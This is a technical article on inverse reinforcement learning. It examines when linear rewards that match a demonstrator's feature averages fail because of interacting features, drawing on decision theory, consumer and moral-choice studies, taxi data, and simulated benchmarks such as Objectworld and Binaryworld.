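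The environment can also make some combinations of two features impossible. If it rules out even one of the four combinations, the averages determine how often each of the other three occurs. Suppose the clerk's boxes are too small to hold both medicine A and medicine B. The joint frequency is then 0 under every policy, and the averages for A and B are the shares of parcels that hold each one alone. Similarly, if every interstate has a high speed limit, the share of driving that is both on an interstate and on a fast road equals the share on interstates. With only three combinations left, some linear reward gives each its true value, so the interaction makes no difference.

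The protection is weaker when the features are less tightly linked. If no policy can spend more than 2% of its time on slow interstates, the joint frequency can vary by at most 0.02. The 2% limit must hold for every policy the learner could choose. A strong correlation in the demonstrations is not enough, because it may come from the demonstrator's own choices. The clerk always ships vaccines with cold packs, for example, but the learner still separates them. The limit can also fail in a transfer environment, such as a city with slow interstates.

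Finally, the interaction may be small. With a coefficient of 0.02, a matched policy loses at most 0.01 per step, whatever the averages are. But many small interactions can add up to a larger loss. Suppose there are twenty features worth 1 each, plus 0.02 for every pair present together. The demonstrator includes all twenty half the time and none the other half, while the learner always includes ten, chosen at random. Both average 10 from the separate features, but the demonstrator averages 0.02 × 190 / 2 = 1.9 from pairs and the learner gets 0.02 × 45 = 0.9. The learner therefore loses 1 out of 11.9, or about 8%. With only two such features, the largest loss would be about 1%.

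### Additive independence

Decision theorists reached the same condition by studying gambles. They describe a person's preferences with a utility function, a score whose expected value is higher for the gambles the person prefers. Two features are additively independent if the person's preferences between gambles depend only on the marginals, the probabilities of each feature's values considered separately from the other feature. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) proves that utility is then a sum of functions, one for each feature.

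The proof for two features requires only two coin tosses. Let (x, y) be any combination and (x₀, y₀) a fixed reference combination.

- Gamble 1 gives (x, y) or (x₀, y₀), each with probability ½.
- Gamble 2 gives (x, y₀) or (x₀, y), each with probability ½.

Each feature is equally likely to take its first or its reference value in both gambles, so the marginals are the same. Someone who cares only about marginals must be indifferent, which means

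½u(x, y) + ½u(x₀, y₀) = ½u(x, y₀) + ½u(x₀, y).

Adding a constant to a utility function changes no preferences, so we can set u(x₀, y₀) to 0. Doubling both sides then gives

u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

The first term on the right depends only on x and the second only on y, so utility is additive. Conversely, if utility is additive, its expected value is the sum of the expected values of its terms, each of which depends on only one marginal.

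In the clerk example, gamble 1 describes the demonstrator, who tosses a coin to decide between sending a full parcel and an empty one. Gamble 2 describes the unlucky learner, who tosses a coin to decide between sending only a vaccine and only a cold pack. By the theorem, therefore, if every combination is possible and matching the marginals always preserves value, the reward must be additive.

It also suggests that a designer could ask the demonstrator, before collecting any data, whether they would mind if the first coin toss were replaced with the second. Someone who minds has preferences that the feature averages can't capture. The designer can ask this without knowing the reward, but needs to suspect the right pair of features.

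Additive utility is a weaker condition than linear reward when features have more than two values, because Fishburn's separate function for each feature can have any shape. For example, if only a patient's first dependent matters, utility can still be additive across features, but the average number of dependents doesn't determine expected utility. Replacing the number with a yes/no feature for "has dependents" solves this problem without any combinations of features.

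A weaker property, utility independence, is easier to satisfy but doesn't make matching safe. It requires only that a person's preferences between gambles on one feature not depend on the fixed value of the other. Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (1971) derives utility formulas from such conditions and shows that additive utility is a special case. Suppose a parcel is worth x + y + xy, so each item is worth 1 alone and the pair is worth 3. A cold pack always improves the parcel, so the property holds. But the coefficient of xy is still 1, and a matched policy can lose ½ per parcel.

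### Picking the best option

A feature that never makes things worse helps a learner who maximises a reward instead of matching averages. In the pure conjunction, any linear reward with positive weights is highest for a full parcel, so this learner always sends both items and earns the maximum.

This works only if the weights are positive. If the demonstrator sends both items in 90% of parcels and nothing in the rest, maximum-entropy learning gives both items positive weights, and the optimal policy for the learned reward always sends both. But if the demonstrator sends both in 40% of parcels, perhaps because supplies are short, each weight is log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4, so the optimal policy for the learned reward sends nothing and earns 0.

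The learner must also be able to obtain every feature. If it has only 50 vaccines and 50 cold packs for 100 parcels, a linear reward again can't distinguish packing them together from packing them separately, so leaving out the interaction can do harm.

Matching averages can do much more harm when context reverses a preference. In the wine example, if the kitchen starts serving fish soup on four evenings in five, a positive weight on red leads to the wrong wine on most evenings.

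Dawes makes the same distinction in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the best-known defence of simple linear models. He compared human judges with linear formulas on five data sets. In one, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.51, and one with equal weights reached 0.60.

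Dawes also reports results for a procedure much like inverse reinforcement learning, in which a researcher fits a linear formula to a judge's judgements and uses it in the judge's place. For the Illinois students, these formulas averaged 0.50, and each predicted better than the judge it was fitted to. Dawes says the usual explanation is that the formula keeps the judge's underlying policy and drops the inconsistency. A linear learner could improve on an inconsistent demonstrator for the same reason. However, Dawes doubts that the judges' weights are special, since random weights did about as well.

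In one of the five data sets, the true value consisted entirely of interactions. Yntema and Torgerson had subjects estimate the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the three properties. An equally weighted sum of the properties had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value, while the subjects' own estimates had an average correlation of 0.84.

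A high correlation of this kind does not make feature matching safe. In a yes/no version of the formula, the value is the number of pairs of features present together. It is 0 with no features or one, 1 with two, and 3 with all three. If all eight combinations are equally common, a linear formula that counts the features present has a correlation of 0.89 with this value, so it ranks options well. A demonstrator who alternates between all three features and none has each feature half the time and earns an average reward of 1.5. A learner who alternates between one feature and two, chosen at random, matches those feature averages but earns an average of only 0.5, a loss of two thirds.

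Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most social choices involve picking the better of several options, which depends on ranking them correctly. A learner that matches averages has to reproduce a mixture of good and bad options rather than pick the highest-ranked one, and a mixture of extremes can have the same average linear score as a mixture of middling options.

Dawes also limits this defence of linear models to cases where higher values of each variable predict a better outcome, whatever the values of the others. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and coding variables to meet this condition. A conjunction comes close enough to meeting it, because adding a cold pack never makes a parcel worse. Preferences don't meet it if a feature can help or hurt depending on the other features. For the both-or-neither preference, with all four combinations equally common, every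 linear score has zero correlation with the true reward.

### How shoppers screen products

Marketing researchers have looked for conjunctions in consumer choice. A shopper with a conjunctive screening rule considers only products that pass every one of several tests, such as having a zoom lens and costing less than $300. A very low price then can't make up for a missing zoom. In *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*, Gilbride and Allenby (2004) fitted a model of this behaviour to a survey of camera choices. In the model, shoppers rule out products that fail their screen and choose among the rest by trading off attributes. They estimated that 92% of respondents screened on at least one attribute. Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, report that conjunctive rules fitted these data better than disjunctive ones, which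 require a product to pass only one of the tests.

Other studies support this. Laroche, Kim and Matsui (2003), in *Which decision heuristics are used in consideration set formation?*, compared five rules that people might use to decide which beer brands and fast-food outlets to consider. The conjunctive rule was the most common for both, ahead of a linear sum. Gilbride and Allenby's *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models* (2006) tested a model in which shoppers have an economic reason to screen on some attributes and not others. It did about as well as an equivalent conjunctive model on data from a commercial survey, and both models allow shoppers to reject a product outright. Hauser, in *Consideration-set heuristics*, argues that screening with simple rules is rational when there are many products or features to evaluate.

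Ignoring these rules can make predictions worse. In *When and how to infer heuristic consideration set rules of consumers*, Bremer, Heitmann and Schreiner (2017) simulated shoppers and tested four methods of inferring their rules. In every scenario, at least one method predicted choices significantly better than a standard survey technique. Because the shoppers were simulated, this is evidence about how missing a screening rule affects predictions, not about how many people use one.

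The 92% figure does not mean that feature matching would fail for 92% of shoppers, because a screen on a single attribute can behave like a very large weight. With several tests, a linear reward can subtract a large penalty for each one a product fails. Every product that passes all the tests then ranks above every product that fails one, and the order among the passing products stays the same. So if at least one product passes, maximising this reward leads to the right purchase. Bell and colleagues make the related point that some additive linear models don't allow trade-offs between attributes.

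Matching also works if the shopper always finds a camera that has a zoom and costs less than $300. Both features then have an average of 1, so every camera the learner buys must have both.

Matching averages can fail when the shopper sometimes buys nothing. If this happens on half of all visits, and the features count as 0 on those visits, both averages are ½. A learner could match them by buying an expensive camera with a zoom on half its visits and a cheap one without a zoom on the other half, so all of its purchases would fail the screen. Adding the feature "bought a camera", whose average is also ½, prevents this. In this environment, the zoom and low-price features can count as 1 only when the learner buys a camera, so every purchase must have both.

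### Who should get the kidney?

People interviewed about a moral decision showed both additive and interacting preferences. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public which patient should receive a donated kidney, and why. Half used thresholds or other nonlinear versions of a feature. Three, for example, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Some who treated waiting time as time on dialysis counted it only once it reached the range of five to ten years, which the interviewers had described as the average life expectancy on dialysis.

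Most of these examples are not interactions. A threshold on one feature can be captured by a yes/no feature for whether the threshold is met, so the reward can remain a weighted sum. Some participants gave each patient a point for every favourable attribute, which is a linear rule with equal weights. Other participants' preferences did depend on combinations. Two of the 20 gave priority to patients with young dependents, so the value they placed on having dependents varied with the dependents' age. Twenty interviews are too few to estimate how common such preferences are, and people's explanations may not match how they decide.

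Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, modeled people's actual choices between pairs of hypothetical transplant patients. They fitted a separate model to each participant in two earlier studies, of 15 and 40 people. The patients differed in four or five features, such as number of dependents, years of life gained and alcohol consumption. A logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the differences between two patients into a probability, predicted 90% of new choices in the first study and 89% in the second. Their own model, which also allowed thresholds and let the value of one feature change how the others counted, predicted 90% in both.

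On average, interactions added almost nothing to predictive accuracy. They also added little for participant P4, who seemed to have a clear interaction. The years of life a patient would gain mattered to P4 only if the patient had no dependents. The more flexible model predicted 78% of P4's choices and the logistic model predicted 76%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests of either model.

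Cousins and colleagues also tested simulated decision-makers with known rules, where the gap was wider, at 89% against 85%. For these tests, however, they switched off the part of the model that handles interactions, so the gain came from allowing nonlinear effects of single features. In the tests on real people, they required each feature's effect to be monotonic because they judged that every feature in the data affected choices that way. The results are therefore weak evidence about preferences whose sign flips with context.

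Similar accuracy on pairs doesn't show that matching averages would be safe. In a simplified version of P4's preferences, with invented values, a patient with dependents is worth 2 regardless of the years gained. A patient without dependents is worth 1 if the transplant would add many years and 0 if it wouldn't. A linear reward with a weight of 2 on "dependents" and 1 on "many years" gets every strict preference right. Its only error is to break ties between patients who both have dependents.

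Suppose this person allocates many kidneys. Half go to patients with dependents who would gain few years, and half to patients without dependents who would gain many, so the average worth is 1.5. A policy that matches both feature averages, ½ each, could instead give half the kidneys to patients with both features and half to patients with neither, which lowers the average worth to 1. A learner that matches averages could therefore lose a third of the value, even though almost no pairwise comparison would have revealed the interaction.

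### Taxi drivers in San Francisco

Route choice is a more direct test because the demonstrators were doing their ordinary work. Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS records of 500 trips by 10 taxis in San Francisco. They represented the road network as 20,531 segments and gave the learners yes/no features for road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. Their method could also build conjunctions of these features. On trips not used for training, they measured how often each method correctly predicted the driver's choice at an intersection and how much of the trip's distance it predicted correctly.

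| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by counting features in the trips | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum entropy, plain features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian learner, plain features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Bayesian learner, learned conjunctions | 86.3% | 48.7% |

The method with conjunctions beat maximum entropy by 6 percentage points on turns, but most of that gap doesn't come from conjunctions. The Bayesian learner with plain features beat maximum entropy by 4.7 points using the same features as maximum entropy. The two Bayesian learners model the driver's choices in the same way, so comparing them is the fair test of what conjunctions add. Conjunctions improved the Bayesian learner by 1.3 points on turns and 1.8 points on routes.

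These gains are modest and not very certain. If the errors of the two methods are independent, the gain on turns is about twice its standard error and the gain on routes about one and a half times. A little of the gain may also come from scoring the conjunction learner with an average over many possible rewards and the plain learner with only the most probable one. When Choi and Kim used the most probable reward for the conjunction learner too, it still predicted 86.2% of turns and 48.4% of routes.

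The experiment can't show how much reward an additive learner would lose, since nobody knows the drivers' true rewards. The average trip was only 2.27 miles, and a city's roads limit which combinations of features a driver can choose. Interactions between features could matter more in other settings or on longer trips.

The learned features suggest that a few combinations did matter to these drivers. Choi and Kim list nine learned features, six of which involve a single property, such as a speed limit above 40 mph. The strongest penalty, −2.40, was for hard left turns. The next strongest, −1.98, was for a conjunction that amounts to making any turn on a highway except a soft right, the kind drivers make to take an exit ramp.

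## How did linear learners fare in experiments with interacting features?

In a simulation, researchers write the reward and generate demonstrations from it, so they can score any learned policy exactly, which they can't do in a study of real taxi drivers. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers built three simulated tests in which the reward depends on combinations of features. Linear learners did badly in all three, though the reasons are less clear.

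### Lawful and outlaw drivers

Levine, Popović and Koltun simulated a highway with two demonstrators in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010). For each driver, the best speed depends on another feature. The "lawful" driver goes fast but slows down in the right lane, while the "outlaw" goes fast but slows down near police cars.

Levine and colleagues compared their method, which builds conjunctions of the features it receives, with two linear learners, the Abbeel–Ng algorithm and maximum margin planning. Maximum margin planning looks for feature weights that make the demonstrator's behaviour score higher than the alternatives by a margin. They later added a "boosted" version of maximum margin planning, which uses decision trees to create new features from existing ones. They ran this version in its standard form and in two forms that each started from a single feature,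 either "speed is 1" or "middle lane".

In the table, "wrong choices" is the share of the demonstrator's choices that a learner mispredicted, and "distance" is the distance between feature expectations.

| Learner | Lawful: wrong choices | Distance | Average speed | Outlaw: wrong choices | Distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| Conjunction builder | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
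| Boosted, from "speed is 1" | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Boosted, from "middle lane" | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 | 25.6% | 0.067 | 1.795 |
| Boosted, standard | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 | 26.7% | 0.090 | 1.056 |
| Maximum margin planning (linear) | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel–Ng (linear) | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

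The lawful demonstrator's average speed is 2.41 and the conjunction builder's is 2.31, but the two linear learners average only 1.07 and 1.05. In the videos, maximum margin planning drives fast for a short distance, then slows to a speed of 1.

The linear learners failed to match even the feature averages, whereas the learner in the parcel examples matched every average and still got the combinations wrong. Average speed is a weighted sum of the features that indicate each speed, so any policy that matched the demonstrator's feature averages would have an average speed of 2.41. The Abbeel–Ng policy's feature expectations are 0.202 away from the lawful demonstrator's, hardly closer than the random policy's, which are 0.220 away.

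That is odd for an algorithm designed to bring this distance close to zero. A likely explanation is that the algorithm matches the averages with a mixture of policies, whereas the comparison scored a single policy. The clerk's mixture, for example, matched the averages exactly, but each of its two policies alone was at a distance of 0.71.

Interactions may not be the main reason for the low speeds either. The standard boosted learner can represent combinations of features, yet it drove at the same average speeds as the linear planner it extends. Levine and colleagues blame its low speeds on the large number of irrelevant features. The linear learners faced the same irrelevant features, so the table can't show how much of their failure came from being unable to represent combinations.

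The boosted learner that started from the feature "speed is 1" comes closest to the failure in the parcel examples. Levine and colleagues chose this feature because driving at a speed of 1 was the other learners' most common mistake, and they expected it to give the best results. In the lawful task, the learner's average speed was 2.410, the same as the demonstrator's to three decimal places. But at times it sped in the right lane, which the lawful driver avoids. In the outlaw task, it frequently sped near police cars.

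So a learner can get an average right and the combinations behind it wrong, even outside a hand-built example. The linear learner did not match all the averages, though. Its distance from them was 0.088, more than three times the conjunction builder's. It made only slightly more wrong choices than the conjunction builder, so the speeding was hard to detect from the numbers. Levine and colleagues discovered it by watching the learned policy drive.

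### Scoring the learned reward

In 2011, Levine, Popović and Koltun published *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, with a new learner and a different way of scoring. Most later tests use the same score, the expected value difference. It takes the reward that a method has learned, finds the best policy for that reward, and measures how much true reward that policy gives up:

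expected value difference = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π\* ] − E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) | π̂ ].

Here R is the true reward, π\* is the optimal policy for R, and π̂ is the optimal policy for the learned reward. A score of 0 means that acting on the learned reward is as good as acting on the true one.

They calculated the score in the environment where the demonstrations took place and in four transfer environments. These were new random environments with the same features and true reward function, but the objects or vehicles were in different places. The learner saw no demonstrations there, so it had to rely on the reward it had already learned.

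The policy π̂ maximises the learned reward instead of matching the demonstrator's feature averages, so the expected value difference doesn't measure the loss of a matched policy. Levine and colleagues used deterministic optimal policies because scoring random ones would have been unfair to methods that don't model the demonstrator's behaviour as random.

Either measure can be larger. In the earlier police example, where c is the penalty for speeding near the police, π̂ always drives fast and loses 0.2c per step, while the matched maximum-entropy policy loses 0.16(1 + c), so the first loss is larger only when c exceeds 4.

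| Penalty c | Expected value difference, per step | Loss of the matched policy, per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.60 |

For a pure conjunction, the expected value difference can be 0 even when the matched policy combines features less often than the demonstrator does. The clerk sends both items in 90% of parcels, while the matched policy does so in only 81%. The expected value difference is still 0, because the best policy for the learned reward always sends both.

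The benchmarks test whether a linear reward is good enough to plan with. A poor score is evidence that the learned reward misses something important, but it doesn't measure how much harm comes from matching feature averages.

### Objectworld

Levine and colleagues used Objectworld, a 32 × 32 grid with coloured objects in random cells. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, with a 30% chance of a random move instead. A cell is worth 1 if it is within three cells of an object of colour 1 and within two cells of an object of colour 2. It is worth −1 if it meets only the first condition, and 0 otherwise. Each object also has an inner colour that doesn't affect the reward, and some versions add more irrelevant colours.

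Let x be 1 near colour 1 and y be 1 near colour 2, and let each be 0 otherwise. The reward is −x + 2xy, which is the sign-flip preference from the wine example. The coefficient of xy is 2, so if the agent could produce any mix of the four combinations of x and y, a matched policy could lose up to 1 unit of reward per step.

The linear reward with the smallest maximum error is y − ½:

| Cell | True reward | Linear fit |
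|---|---|---|
| Near both colours | 1 | ½ |
| Near colour 1 only | −1 | −½ |
| Near colour 2 only | 0 | ½ |
| Near neither | 0 | −½ |

This fit ignores colour 1 and sends the agent to any object of colour 2, where the agent earns 1 or 0 depending on what else is nearby. The fit's correlation with the true reward would still be 0.71 if all four combinations were equally common.

Levine and colleagues gave the learners the features in two forms. The discrete form has a yes/no feature for each colour and each distance from 1 to 32, so it includes "within three cells of colour 1" and "within two cells of colour 2" but not their combination. The continuous form gives only the distance to the nearest object of each colour, and a weighted sum of these distances can't represent a sharp cut-off at three cells, even for one colour. The discrete form therefore isolates the effect of interactions better.

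Levine and colleagues gave the learners between 4 and 128 eight-step demonstrations from a demonstrator who sometimes made mistakes, and repeated each test in eight random environments. From 16 demonstrations on, their new method, which models the reward as a smooth nonlinear function of the features, found rewards that performed as well as the true one. Linear maximum entropy improved with more demonstrations but always performed worse than the new method. A variant that favours small weights, to cope with irrelevant features, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. With continuous features, the linear learner did even worse.

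The 2010 conjunction builder also performed worse, although it can represent "near both colours". This again suggests that being able to represent the right combination is not enough to learn it. Levine and colleagues think the method did worse because it assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally. In their example, it learned an overly complicated reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes looked like deliberate choices.

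The experiments also included the Abbeel–Ng projection method, the Syed–Schapire algorithm and several margin-based methods, but the main plots omit them because maximum entropy and the method that builds conjunctions of features consistently did better. Maximum entropy was therefore one of the stronger linear learners in these tests.

Other groups got similar results. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou, Abbeel and colleagues (2015) found that three linear learners could not capture the objectworld reward, and that two nonlinear ones did better in both training and transfer. This check was not fully independent, because they ran the older methods with Levine and colleagues' software.

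### Why the gap grew in new environments

In Levine and colleagues' 2011 highway test, the agent drives on a three-lane road where all other vehicles move at the same constant speed, and it can go up to four times as fast. The demonstrator drives as fast as possible but avoids going more than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, the nonlinear learner did only modestly better than the others on the training highway but much better on new highways. A second task, in which the driver avoids going more than twice the speed of traffic in the right lane, gave similar results.

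They explain that the earlier methods learned a reasonable reward for the training highway but expressed it through the wrong features. A small objectworld example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in the training grid, every object of colour 2 happens to lie close to one of colour 1, so no cell is near colour 2 only. The linear reward −x + 2y is then correct everywhere in that grid:

| Cell | True reward | Learned reward | In the training grid? |
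|---|---|---|---|
| Near both colours | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Near colour 1 only | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| Near neither | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Near colour 2 only | 0 | 2 | No |

The expected value difference is 0 in training. If a new grid has an object of colour 2 by itself, the cells around it have the highest learned reward. The agent goes there and stays, earning 0 per step when it could have earned 1 near both colours. More demonstrations in the training grid wouldn't help, because that grid has no cells near colour 2 alone.

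Irrelevant features make such coincidences more likely. The highway learners had 16 features for vehicles ahead of the agent, which gave the distance to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle in the same lane, the lane to the left, the lane to the right, and any lane. They had more features for vehicles behind. If every police vehicle on the training highway has a motorcycle beside it, the demonstrations don't show which of the two matters. A reward that penalises motorcycles would work well on that highway but fail on one where police vehicles appear without motorcycles.

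A linear reward also can't make the value of speed depend on whether police are nearby, but on a particular highway it may still steer the agent along a route where the conflict rarely arises. Levine and colleagues don't report which features the linear learners relied on, so these are only possible explanations.

The researchers also had people drive in the simulator, and gave the learners between 2 and 16 of these demonstrations. The nonlinear learner again did best. Its reward correctly penalised speeding near police vehicles, while the linear and conjunction-building learners did not capture this relationship accurately. The people were trying to follow a policy that the researchers had chosen, so the experiment tests how human mistakes affect the methods, not whether drivers naturally have such preferences.

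Jin and colleagues ran a similar police task and measured the probability of speeding as well as the expected value difference. The probability of speeding is useful because it directly measures the combination the demonstrator avoids. It was lowest for their own nonlinear method. But the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of matching averages, which would require a learner that matches the demonstrator's averages for speed and for being near the police.

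Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tests that would be hard for linear rewards. They expect maximum entropy to do about as well as their own method when a designer already has features whose weighted sum gives the true reward, but they add that this is often difficult to ensure in practice. The benchmarks don't show how often it is difficult, because every one of them has an interaction built in.

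### Binaryworld

In objectworld, a single feature still helps predict the reward, since cells near colour 2 are better on average. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a test in which single features help very little. Every cell of a grid is randomly red or blue, and an agent's reward depends on the 3 × 3 block centred on its cell. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are blue, and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine features gives the colour of one cell in the block.

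Changing one cell from red to blue can turn the best block into the worst, or the worst into a neutral one. Yet the colour of a single cell is a weak predictor of reward. Suppose that a block with exactly four blue cells earns 1, a block with exactly five earns −1, and all 512 colour patterns are equally common. If a given cell is blue, the block has exactly four blue cells when three of the other eight are blue, which happens in 56 of 256 patterns. It has exactly five when four of the others are blue, which happens in 70 of 256. The average reward is then (56 − 70)/256, or about −0.05. If the cell is red, the average is about +0.05.

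The linear fit with the smallest average squared error gives all nine cells the same small negative weight for being blue. Its correlation with the true reward is only 0.23, compared with 0.71 in objectworld. It also ranks the blocks badly, giving the highest score to a block with no blue cells, whose true reward is 0.

Matching averages could lead to even worse results. Suppose the demonstrator always stays in blocks with exactly four blue cells and visits all such patterns equally often. Each of the nine cells is then blue 4/9 of the time, and the demonstrator earns 1 per step. A learner could spend 80% of its time in blocks with five blue cells, with all patterns equally common, and 20% in blocks with none. Each cell would be blue 0.8 × 5/9 = 4/9 of the time, so every average would match the demonstrator's, but the learner would earn −0.8 per step. The loss of 1.8 is 90% of the full range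 between the best and worst blocks. A real grid would restrict which patterns the agent could visit and how often, so the largest possible loss would usually be smaller.

Wulfmeier and colleagues generated demonstrations from the optimal policy with 30% random actions and scored the learners by expected value difference in training and transfer environments. Linear maximum entropy did badly in both. Their own learner, which uses a neural network for the reward, captured the pattern. The 2011 nonlinear method needed many more demonstrations because it assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, whereas in this experiment a difference of one cell can change the reward from 1 to −1.

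Choi and Kim's conjunction-based learner, which had slightly improved predictions of taxi routes, also did poorly on Binaryworld. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that conjunctions describe a reward that depends on a count inefficiently. Binaryworld is hard for several kinds of nonlinear learner as well as for linear ones. Jin and colleagues reran the test and found that the 2011 method did satisfactorily in training but much worse than their own method in transfer, so a good training score can be misleading for nonlinear rewards too.

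Few practical preferences are likely to resemble this one. A person who cares about the number of blue cells would rarely love four, hate five and be indifferent to three and six. Binaryworld therefore tells us more about what a learner can represent than about how much worse a linear learner would perform in ordinary use.

### Experiments from 2026

Recent studies still often assume linear rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to choose the environments in which a demonstrator should act so that the learned reward will work in others. Its guarantees and tests cover only linear rewards in small, finite environments. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also combines its reward terms linearly, and cites Ng and Russell's 2000 argument that the features can capture any nonlinearity.

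Even an ObjectWorld test may not include interacting features. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a 10 × 10 version with 16 yes/no features for the colours of the nearest objects. One of its simulated demonstrators likes cells where the nearest object is blue and dislikes those where it is red. This reward is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear learner's success there would not show whether it can handle combinations.

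Rusu and colleagues returned to the original interacting reward, using a 32 × 32 grid with 50 objects and repeating each condition 16 times. They compared linear maximum entropy with a neural-network reward and with rewards based on the distance between a state's features and a learned target point. Two of the distance-based rewards used a curved, "hyperbolic" space, and both did better than all the other rewards in training and in four transfer environments. Their advantage was also clear in grids with more objects.

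This experiment fills part of a gap in the earlier ones by scoring the random policy from the soft equations as well as the optimal policy. In maximum-entropy fitting with a linear reward, the random policy is meant to match the demonstrator's averages in training. The hyperbolic rewards did better under both policies, so the linear learner's poor result doesn't depend on switching to a deterministic policy. However, there is no reason to expect either policy to match a demonstrator's averages in the transfer environments.

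Rusu and colleagues used only continuous distances as features, so the linear learner lacked both the combination and the sharp cut-offs. Their comparison of squared-distance and hyperbolic rewards helps to separate the two. A reward based on ordinary squared distance is nonlinear, but it can't represent interactions because it adds a separate term for each feature. The hyperbolic rewards, which can represent interactions, did better. This suggests that interactions matter, although the two kinds of reward also treat individual features differently.

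In a study of museum visitors, each reward was fitted to 18 recorded paths, and four others were used for the final test. One of the hyperbolic rewards gave the smallest errors in predicting where visitors walked and where they finished. However, the test used only four paths and measured errors in position rather than loss of reward.

The correlation between the fitted interactions and the pairs of exhibits that the same visitors tended to approach also depended on the kind of reward. It was 0.52 for the hyperbolic reward that predicted best. For the neural network, which can also represent interactions, it was 0.21 and not statistically significant in a test that shuffled the exhibit labels (p = 0.08).

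## How many combinations must be added to the feature list?

The methods that handled Objectworld can all represent combinations of features. A linear learner can represent them too if someone adds them to its feature list. For two yes/no features x and y, adding only the product xy is enough. The average of xy is the joint frequency j.

In the one-parcel-a-day example, the demonstrator's feature expectations become (½, ½, ½). A learner that matches them has j = ½, so the shares of parcels with only a vaccine, p − j, and with only a cold pack, q − j, are both 0. Its table of joint frequencies therefore matches the demonstrator's. With the longer list, every reward that depends only on two yes/no features is also in the feature span.

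The Abbeel–Ng algorithm can no longer stop at the useless mixture. Starting from "vaccine only", the first weights are (−½, ½, ½), under which "cold pack only" and "both" tie for best. If the software picks "cold pack only", the algorithm again moves to an equal mixture of the two single items. But this mixture's feature expectations are (½, ½, 0), a distance of ½ from the demonstrator's. The next weights are (0, 0, ½), so the best policy is to send both.

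Maximum entropy changes in a similar way. In the police example, the demonstrator's average for "police and fast" is 0, so the gradient for its weight is 0 minus the learner's frequency. This is negative as long as the learner ever speeds near the police, so the weight keeps falling and the frequency of speeding near the police shrinks towards zero.

### The cost of a longer list

A designer who doesn't know which combination matters could add all of them. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's value is at most ε below the demonstrator's if the number of demonstrated trajectories m satisfies

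m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. The table allows a loss of 0.1 per step, so ε(1−γ) = 0.1, and sets δ to 0.05.

| Feature list | Features | Trajectories that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 single features | 20 | 27,000 |
| Singles and pairs | 210 | 380,000 |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 1,350 | 2.9 million |
| Every combination | 1,048,575 | 3.7 billion |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the derivation shows where they are loose. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sample average is far from the true average. For a discounted total between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the chance of an error above τ is at most 2 exp(−2mτ²(1−γ)²), and the chance that at least one of k features has such an error is at most k times that. Setting τ = ε/(2√k) keeps the straight-line distance between the true and estimated averages within ε/2, and solving for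 m gives the formula above.

The factor k therefore comes from guarding against an error on every feature at once. But Abbeel and Ng also assume that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the error in value can't exceed the largest error on any single feature. A learner that limits this largest error, instead of the straight-line distance, can use τ = ε/2. This removes the factor k and lowers the first three rows of the table to about 1,300, 1,800 and 2,200 trajectories.

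Planning may therefore take more effort than collecting demonstrations, because each round requires solving a complete planning problem. Abbeel and Ng's limit on the number of rounds grows in proportion to k log(k/(ε(1−γ))), where k is the number of features. With the same accuracy as before, adding all pairs raises this limit by a factor of 15, and adding all pairs and triples raises it by a factor of 121.

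The weights can also grow. Without its constant, the both-or-neither preference is −x − y + 2xy, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 4. An error of 0.01 in each average can therefore lower the reward by 0.04 per step.

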